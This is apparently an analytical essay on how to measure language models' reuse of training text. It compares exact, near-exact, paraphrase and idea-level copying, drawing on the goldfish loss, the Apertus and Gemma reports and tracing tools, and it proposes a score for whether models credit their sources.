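| Ordinary | 85% | 97% |
| Goldfish loss | 0% | 75% |
| Never trained on the texts | 0% | 5% |

The goldfish model is the clearest case of reuse that an exact-match score misses. It copied nothing exactly, but its BERTScore was much closer to that of the model that had memorised the texts than to that of the model that had never read them. Some of this similarity comes from leftover wording, because the goldfish model also shared more words with the originals than the model that had never read them did. But Hans and colleagues conclude that paraphrases "might still be leaked".

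The goldfish loss didn't hide which texts a model was trained on, either. In another experiment, a test based on how well the model predicted each article still identified 88.5 per cent of the training articles, with a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand.

### What the Apertus result leaves out

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used a version of the goldfish loss on a much larger scale. They trained the open Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. They inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, into the training data between one and 128 times, then had the models continue them for 500 tokens.

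The average ROUGE-L score was about 0.18 however often a passage had appeared, much the same as the baseline for passages that hadn't been inserted. Repetitive output did not explain the low scores. When the models always chose the most likely token, they tended to repeat themselves, and repetitive text gets a low ROUGE-L score whether or not the model has memorised the passage. But with random sampling, the text was about as varied as real prose, and the score stayed at the baseline.

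*Apertus* doesn't include an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model for comparison, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar comparison on a smaller scale. An ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures. A model trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, even though the loss ignored only 2 per cent of tokens.

The method failed on some famous texts. Of 10,672 passages, 22 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works like the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays. These works appear across the web in slightly different versions. A different line break can change which tokens the method ignores, so the model can learn from one version what it missed in another. A bestselling novel that people quote and copy widely might have the same problem.

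This part of Hernández-Cano and colleagues' evaluation, titled "Verbatim Memorization", measures only shared wording, using ROUGE-L and the longest unbroken run of shared text. A model could have learned the plot of every inserted passage and still score 0.18.

This gap would be fairly easy to fill. The models and the inserted passages are public, so anyone could write questions about what happens in them and test whether Apertus answers better for passages that appeared 128 times than for passages the researchers didn't insert. Obscure passages would work best, because the model could have learned about better-known ones elsewhere.

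### Disguised copying or ordinary learning

Suppose a model produces fewer exact copies but more paraphrases after a developer applies one of these methods. The model may still contain the passages and have started rewording them, or it may have learned the information in them and now state it in different words. Developers want models to learn information this second way, because a medical chatbot that couldn't restate the drug doses in its training text would be useless.

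A model can stop writing out a passage and still have it memorised. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, took 16,000 snippets that a model had memorised and trained it to prefer paraphrases written by a larger model. In one version, they added a switch that allowed or discouraged copying. With copying discouraged, Tulu 3 8B closely reproduced 7.6 per cent of test snippets from the web, down from 19.9 per cent before the training. With copying allowed, it could still recite the openings of famous books and poems 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent before. Chen and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't directly target copied events, characters or style.

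But there is good evidence for ordinary learning too. In Hans and colleagues' experiments, adding Wikipedia to the training data improved the goldfish models' answers to yes-or-no questions as much as it improved the ordinary models' answers. As in *FictionalQA*, the goldfish models seem to have learned facts without memorising the text. Learning facts and memorising text may still be hard to separate inside a model. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that exact recall is hard to prevent because it is entangled with general language ability.

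Hans and colleagues interpret the same BERTScore result both as a sign that paraphrases may leak and as a sign that the model has kept useful knowledge. BERTScore can't show which interpretation is right.

The difference hardly matters to the scientist who discovered the effect of warm roofs, because she needs credit for the finding either way, but it matters a great deal to the developer. If the model is rewording copied passages, the method has failed and needs fixing. If the model has learned the finding, the method has worked, and the remaining problem is that the model doesn't name the source.

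An experiment could separate exact copying from idea-level reuse by varying the wording a model reads while keeping the content the same. Researchers would invent several hundred findings and write two articles about each, A and B, with different examples, incidental details and order of points. For each finding, they would randomly assign a model to train on article A, article B or neither. They would train models this way with and without the goldfish loss, or another method they wanted to test, then give each model the opening of article A and ask it to continue.

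Judges who didn't know what each model had been trained on would compare the continuations with article A, ignoring shared wording. If the models had learned only the finding, continuations from those trained on A would resemble it no more closely than continuations from those trained on B. If the models were paraphrasing the article, continuations from those trained on A would repeat its examples and follow its order in new words. Continuations from models trained on neither article would show how much resemblance comes from the topic and the prompt.

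The answer would probably be a mixture, and this design could measure the proportions. The gap between models trained on A and those trained on B would show how much a model takes from a particular article. The gap between models trained on B and those trained on neither would show how much a model has learned about the finding. If a method reduced exact copies but widened the gap between the A and B models, it would be replacing exact copies with reworded ones.

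Researchers have already tried most parts of this experiment separately. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues randomly chose which of two wordings a model would read, and *FictionalQA* used invented events. The experiment could also start small, since Hans and colleagues needed only 100 articles and a publicly downloadable model to show that the goldfish loss stops exact copying.

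## Separate scores, a single score, or a measure of credit

A tester who has counted a model's exact copies, near-exact copies and borrowed ideas still has to decide what to publish. The main options are:

- the number of exact matches only
- a separate score for each level of reuse
- one weighted score that combines the levels
- a measure of whether the model credits the people whose contributions it uses

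The choice can decide which of two models looks better.

### Two invented models

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 outputs from each of two models, A and B, and assigns each output to one class based on the closest copying it contains. The example leaves out paraphrases to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Model | Exact | Near-exact | Idea-level | No reuse found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
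| B | 5 | 40 | 200 | 755 |

If the tester publishes only the exact matches, B looks ten times better than A. Separate scores would also show that B is slightly better on near-exact copies and twice as bad on ideas, but they wouldn't determine which is better overall.

A weighted score does name a winner. The tester multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × exact + w₂ × near-exact + w₃ × idea-level

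A music publisher, who cares mostly about wording, might choose weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.3. Model A then scores 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 and model B scores 5 + 32 + 60 = 97, so B is better. A scientist who agrees with Bouville might choose 0.1, 0.1 and 1. Now A scores 5 + 5 + 100 = 110 and B scores 0.5 + 4 + 200 = 204.5, so B is worse, with nearly twice A's score.

The models behaved the same way in both cases. If the publisher keeps the weights of 1 and 0.8 for wording, B stops being the better model once the weight for ideas passes 0.53. Experiments can't settle whether a borrowed idea is 0.4 or 0.6 times as bad as an exact copy, because that is the ethical question Bouville and his critics were arguing about. A publisher who reports only the total takes a position on that question without telling readers what it is.

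Combined scores can mislead even when they involve no ethical weights. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared how much training text open models reproduced when the prompts contained none and when the prompts were the openings of training documents. They combined the results into one number, p / (p + c), where p is the rate without training text in the prompt and c is the rate with it. A model that reproduces training text 1 per cent of the time in both conditions scores 0.5, and so does a model that does so 20 per cent of the time. Barmina and colleagues therefore always publish p and c next to the combined score. A tester who wants a weighted score for reuse should likewise publish the counts and the weights next to it.

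### What a developer, an author and a court would learn

| Design | A developer | An author | A court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | Whether a change in training reduced word-for-word copying | Whether the model recites her text, if the tester tried it | Evidence that the model memorised a work, if the matches come from that work |
| Separate scores | Which kinds of reuse the change reduced, and which it didn't | The result for the kind of reuse that would hurt her most | Evidence of near-exact copying too, and retold plots to compare with a novel |
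| One weighted score | Whether the new version beats the old one, by the developer's own weights | Very little, unless she agrees with the weights | Almost nothing, because the weights have no legal meaning |
| Credit | Whether the system names the sources it should | Whether people who use her findings are likely to see her name | Little about infringement, because naming the source doesn't prevent it |

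A court would need results for the work in dispute, and would need to know how the tester got them. Lemley and Cooper warn that some published studies of "extraction" use procedures that could count chance output as memorised text. Even with a sound procedure, a low score proves much less than a high one, so these tests can help an author in court more than they can help a developer.

Developers also have to consider how much work each test takes. A program can check for matching words after every change to a model, but expert judges can't read a thousand outputs every week. A sensible developer would run the wording tests constantly and check a sample of outputs for borrowed ideas and missing credit before each release.

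### How a credit score could work

A chatbot's answer makes no claim to originality, so to apply Bouville's criterion a judge has to imagine that a user publishes the answer under his or her own name. The judge could then work through each output as follows:

1. Look for the likely source of each substantial claim or passage.
2. Decide whether the output uses a contribution that belongs to someone in particular. Bouville has a useful test for scientific writing. If a writer could reword the passage so that it no longer needed a citation, the writer has borrowed only words. For a poem or a novel, distinctive wording counts as a contribution too.
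3. Check whether the output names the source, and makes clear what came from it.
4. If it doesn't, rate how much of the answer's apparent originality a proper citation would remove, from almost none to all of it.

Suppose judges do this for models A and B. They find that most of the copied wording is boilerplate or routine background, but 30 of A's 100 wording cases and 15 of B's 45 contain somebody's contribution. All the idea-level cases contain one by definition, so 130 of A's outputs and 215 of B's should name a source. If A names the source in 26 of them and B in 172, A has left out credit 104 times and B 43 times.

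So B could reuse twice as many ideas as A and still do better at crediting their authors. None of the other designs would show this. The judges' ratings in step 4 could change the result again, for example if B's 43 omissions were whole discoveries and most of A's were minor points.

A credit score can't replace the wording scores, though. A chatbot that recited all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and credited J. K. Rowling would get a perfect credit score. A credit score also has to treat a wrong citation as a missing one. Otherwise, a developer could raise the score by having the model attach plausible references to everything.

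### What developers publish now

Google has published separate scores for several of its models, but they measure only the copying of words. *Gemma* (2024), its first report on a family of downloadable models, gives one rate for exact memorisation and another for "approximate" memorisation. Google used the prefix–suffix test with a 50-token suffix, and counted a continuation as approximate if it was within an edit distance of 10 per cent of the original, or about five changes in 50 tokens.

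Google said it included the approximate rate to capture "potential paraphrased memorizations", but a limit of 10 per cent is far too strict for that. Even the near-exact version of the gull sentence would exceed it, since it is eight word edits away from a 30-word original. These scores therefore cover only exact and near-exact copying, not paraphrases or ideas.

Separate scores are still worth having. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that Google's newer models memorised much less than earlier ones, and that approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of commercial models, gives the earlier ratios. The last column of the table can be calculated from the ratios if the approximate totals include the exact copies.

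| Model | Approximate memorisation compared with exact | Share of these copies that an exact-match test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 times | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 24 times | 96% |

An exact-match score would have detected most of the copying that Google found in the first Gemma but almost none of the copying it found in Gemma 3. Google's figures for both exact and near-exact copying fell between the two models, but exact copying fell faster.

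In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google calls approximate memorisation "a less severe form of memorization", which implicitly gives it less weight than exact memorisation. That weighting is doubtful. When a model reproduces an author's paragraph with two words changed, the author loses as much credit as if the model had copied it exactly, and probably has much the same copyright complaint.

Google used the same two measures for *VaultGemma* (2025), a small model trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single sequence of text can affect the model much. Google tested roughly a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation of either kind. In both this report and the one on Gemma 3, it adds a footnote saying that it isn't implying that a model "contains" its training data, evidently because it expects lawyers to read these scores.

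The newest report in the series, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), is less informative because it gives no memorisation rates. Google says only that it filtered the training data to reduce, among other things, "the risk of recitation". Outsiders can download Gemma 4 and test it on famous books, but they can't repeat Google's earlier measurements without the training data.

Some smaller projects do publish figures. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model by giving it the first half of each of 965 training documents and comparing its continuation with the rest. The comparison used edit distance and ChrF++, which scores the short sequences of characters and words that two texts share. The few documents it flagged included a long Estonian text of medical instructions that appeared several times in the training data.

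*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web pages, reports that in more than 99 per cent of samples, models copied six or fewer words before diverging from the original. It also reports BLEU-4 scores, which measure overlap in strings of up to four words. Both projects have more than one score, but all the scores compare wording, so they can't show whether the multilingual model would give the same medical instructions in other words.

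### What tracing tools can credit

To measure credit, a tester first has to find the sources. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of it for text that matches a chatbot's answer. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest strings in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
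2. For each string, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in it, and keeps the strings with the lowest results. These are usually long or contain rare words. An average answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 strings.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each string.
4. It merges overlapping strings, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

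Because the index stores the training text in sorted order, the search takes about 4.5 seconds. The user can then open a matching document and often follow a link to the original web page.

This helps with copied wording. Any company could build such a tool for its own chatbot, since it has the training data. Outsiders can build one only for models whose developers release that data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did this for Apertus by publishing the scripts needed to rebuild its training data.

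But a matching document isn't necessarily the source. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or citations for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. Its writer may well have got the phrase from somewhere else.

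Widely copied text causes a similar problem. Barmina and colleagues tested their faster version of the tool on 360 passages from known training documents, and it returned the source document for 357 of them. The other three passages each appeared in more than ten documents, and the ten retrieved did not include the source. All ten contained the passage, so the match was correct, but it could not be used to identify who wrote the words.

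The tool fails much more often when text is reworded. *OLMoTrace* matches only identical strings, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in computer code broke up the matches. With seven-token extracts, the tool still did better than a rival method, but with extracts of more than 15 tokens it was much worse at ranking the true source first. Like an ordinary plagiarism checker, it would probably miss the study of warm roofs that Carl needs to cite.

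Other tools rank documents by how well they support an answer, even if the wording differs. *DataDignity* (2026) describes one such tool as an aid to human review and says that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the output. A high rank may still be enough for a credit score, because a judge who finds that an earlier paper reported the same result can ask for a citation without proving that the model learned it there.

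### Objections to scoring ideas and credit

Scores for idea-level reuse may be too unreliable to publish. The program that Lee and colleagues used found only 30 per cent of the idea matches in their test, and 38 per cent of the matches it flagged were wrong. These errors would do little harm to a comparison of two models if they affected both equally. If model A reused ideas in 100 outputs and model B in 200, the program would flag about 48 outputs from A and 97 from B, so B would still have twice as many. But if B reworded its sources more thoroughly, so that the program found only 15 per cent of its cases, the two models would look the same.

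For now, nobody should rank models or block a release on an automatic score for ideas alone. This is a reason to publish the score with its error rate and a human baseline, or to write "not measured" in the table. If a developer leaves the column out, readers may forget that there is idea-level reuse to measure.

Scores for wording need baselines too. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports OLMo 3 32B's score alongside that of a reference model, which serves as the baseline. OLMo 3 completed 1.6 per cent of a set of Python functions almost word for word, and the reference model completed 1.2 per cent. Most of the raw score is therefore weak evidence of what OLMo 3 memorised from that set. Findings published after the model's training ended could provide the baseline for ideas, much as text from outside the training data does for wording in *Extractable Memorization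 From First Principles*.

A more serious worry is that a score for ideas would penalise learning. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy and had no detectable memorisation, answered 11 per cent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40 per cent for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Gemma 3 also had a newer design, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who tried to eliminate idea-level reuse would produce a model with very little knowledge.

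This is a good argument against treating idea-level reuse as a fault, though not against counting it, and it is why the weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 1 would make a bad training target. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the suppression of memorised text separately from the model's usefulness, and a tester can separate reuse from credit in the same way. A chatbot that tells Carl that warm roofs make gulls lay early reuses the idea just as much whether or not it names the study, but only the missing credit should count against a model.

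Targets that count only exact matches have the opposite problem, because they reward disguised copying. Bouville complained that universities teach students to write so as to avoid plagiarism, which makes pointless rewording a valuable skill. A developer with an exact-match target has a similar incentive to train a model to paraphrase. Google's figures don't show that this has happened, since its near-exact rates also fell. Readers know this only because Google published both exact and near-exact rates, and nobody has comparable figures for paraphrases.

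Choosing what to count involves an ethical judgment, though some engineers may feel that rules about credit between scholars don't belong in a technical metric. The counts themselves don't depend on those rules, because model A has 50 near-exact copies whatever anyone thinks of plagiarism. But publishing only exact matches is the same as using weights of 1, 0 and 0. That is a much stronger ethical position than Bouville's, and few people would defend it if they had to state it openly. Separate scores let the engineers publish the counts and leave the weights to the reader.

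The right weights also depend on the kind of text. Barmina and colleagues tested four combinations of model and training data. With no prompt, or a single common word, three of the four reproduced about as much training text as they did when prompted with the opening of a training document, or more. Most of it was duplicated software licences, code and templates. The models reproduced much less when prompted with ordinary sentences. Testers should therefore report fiction, news, science and code separately.

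Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, doubt that any one system of attribution could suit everyone. A reporter needs credit for a newsworthy claim, but nobody needs credit for the fact that grass is green. Authors also want different things. Some mainly want to be paid, which a general licence could provide for without tracing each output, while others want to become known as experts, which requires naming them. Wührl and colleagues propose that creators, users and companies negotiate the criteria for each field. That would be fairer than letting developers choose the scoring weights, though large companies would have far more power in the negotiations than individual authors. Testers can publish separate counts of verbatim and idea-level reuse without waiting for an agreement.

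Scoring each kind of text separately would need much larger samples, however. Model B's five exact copies in 1,000 outputs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, and dividing them among four kinds of text would leave one or two in each. A matching program can easily check 100,000 outputs, but experts can't. The scores for ideas and credit would therefore have to cover fewer kinds of text, starting with those where a missing citation does the most damage, such as scientific papers.
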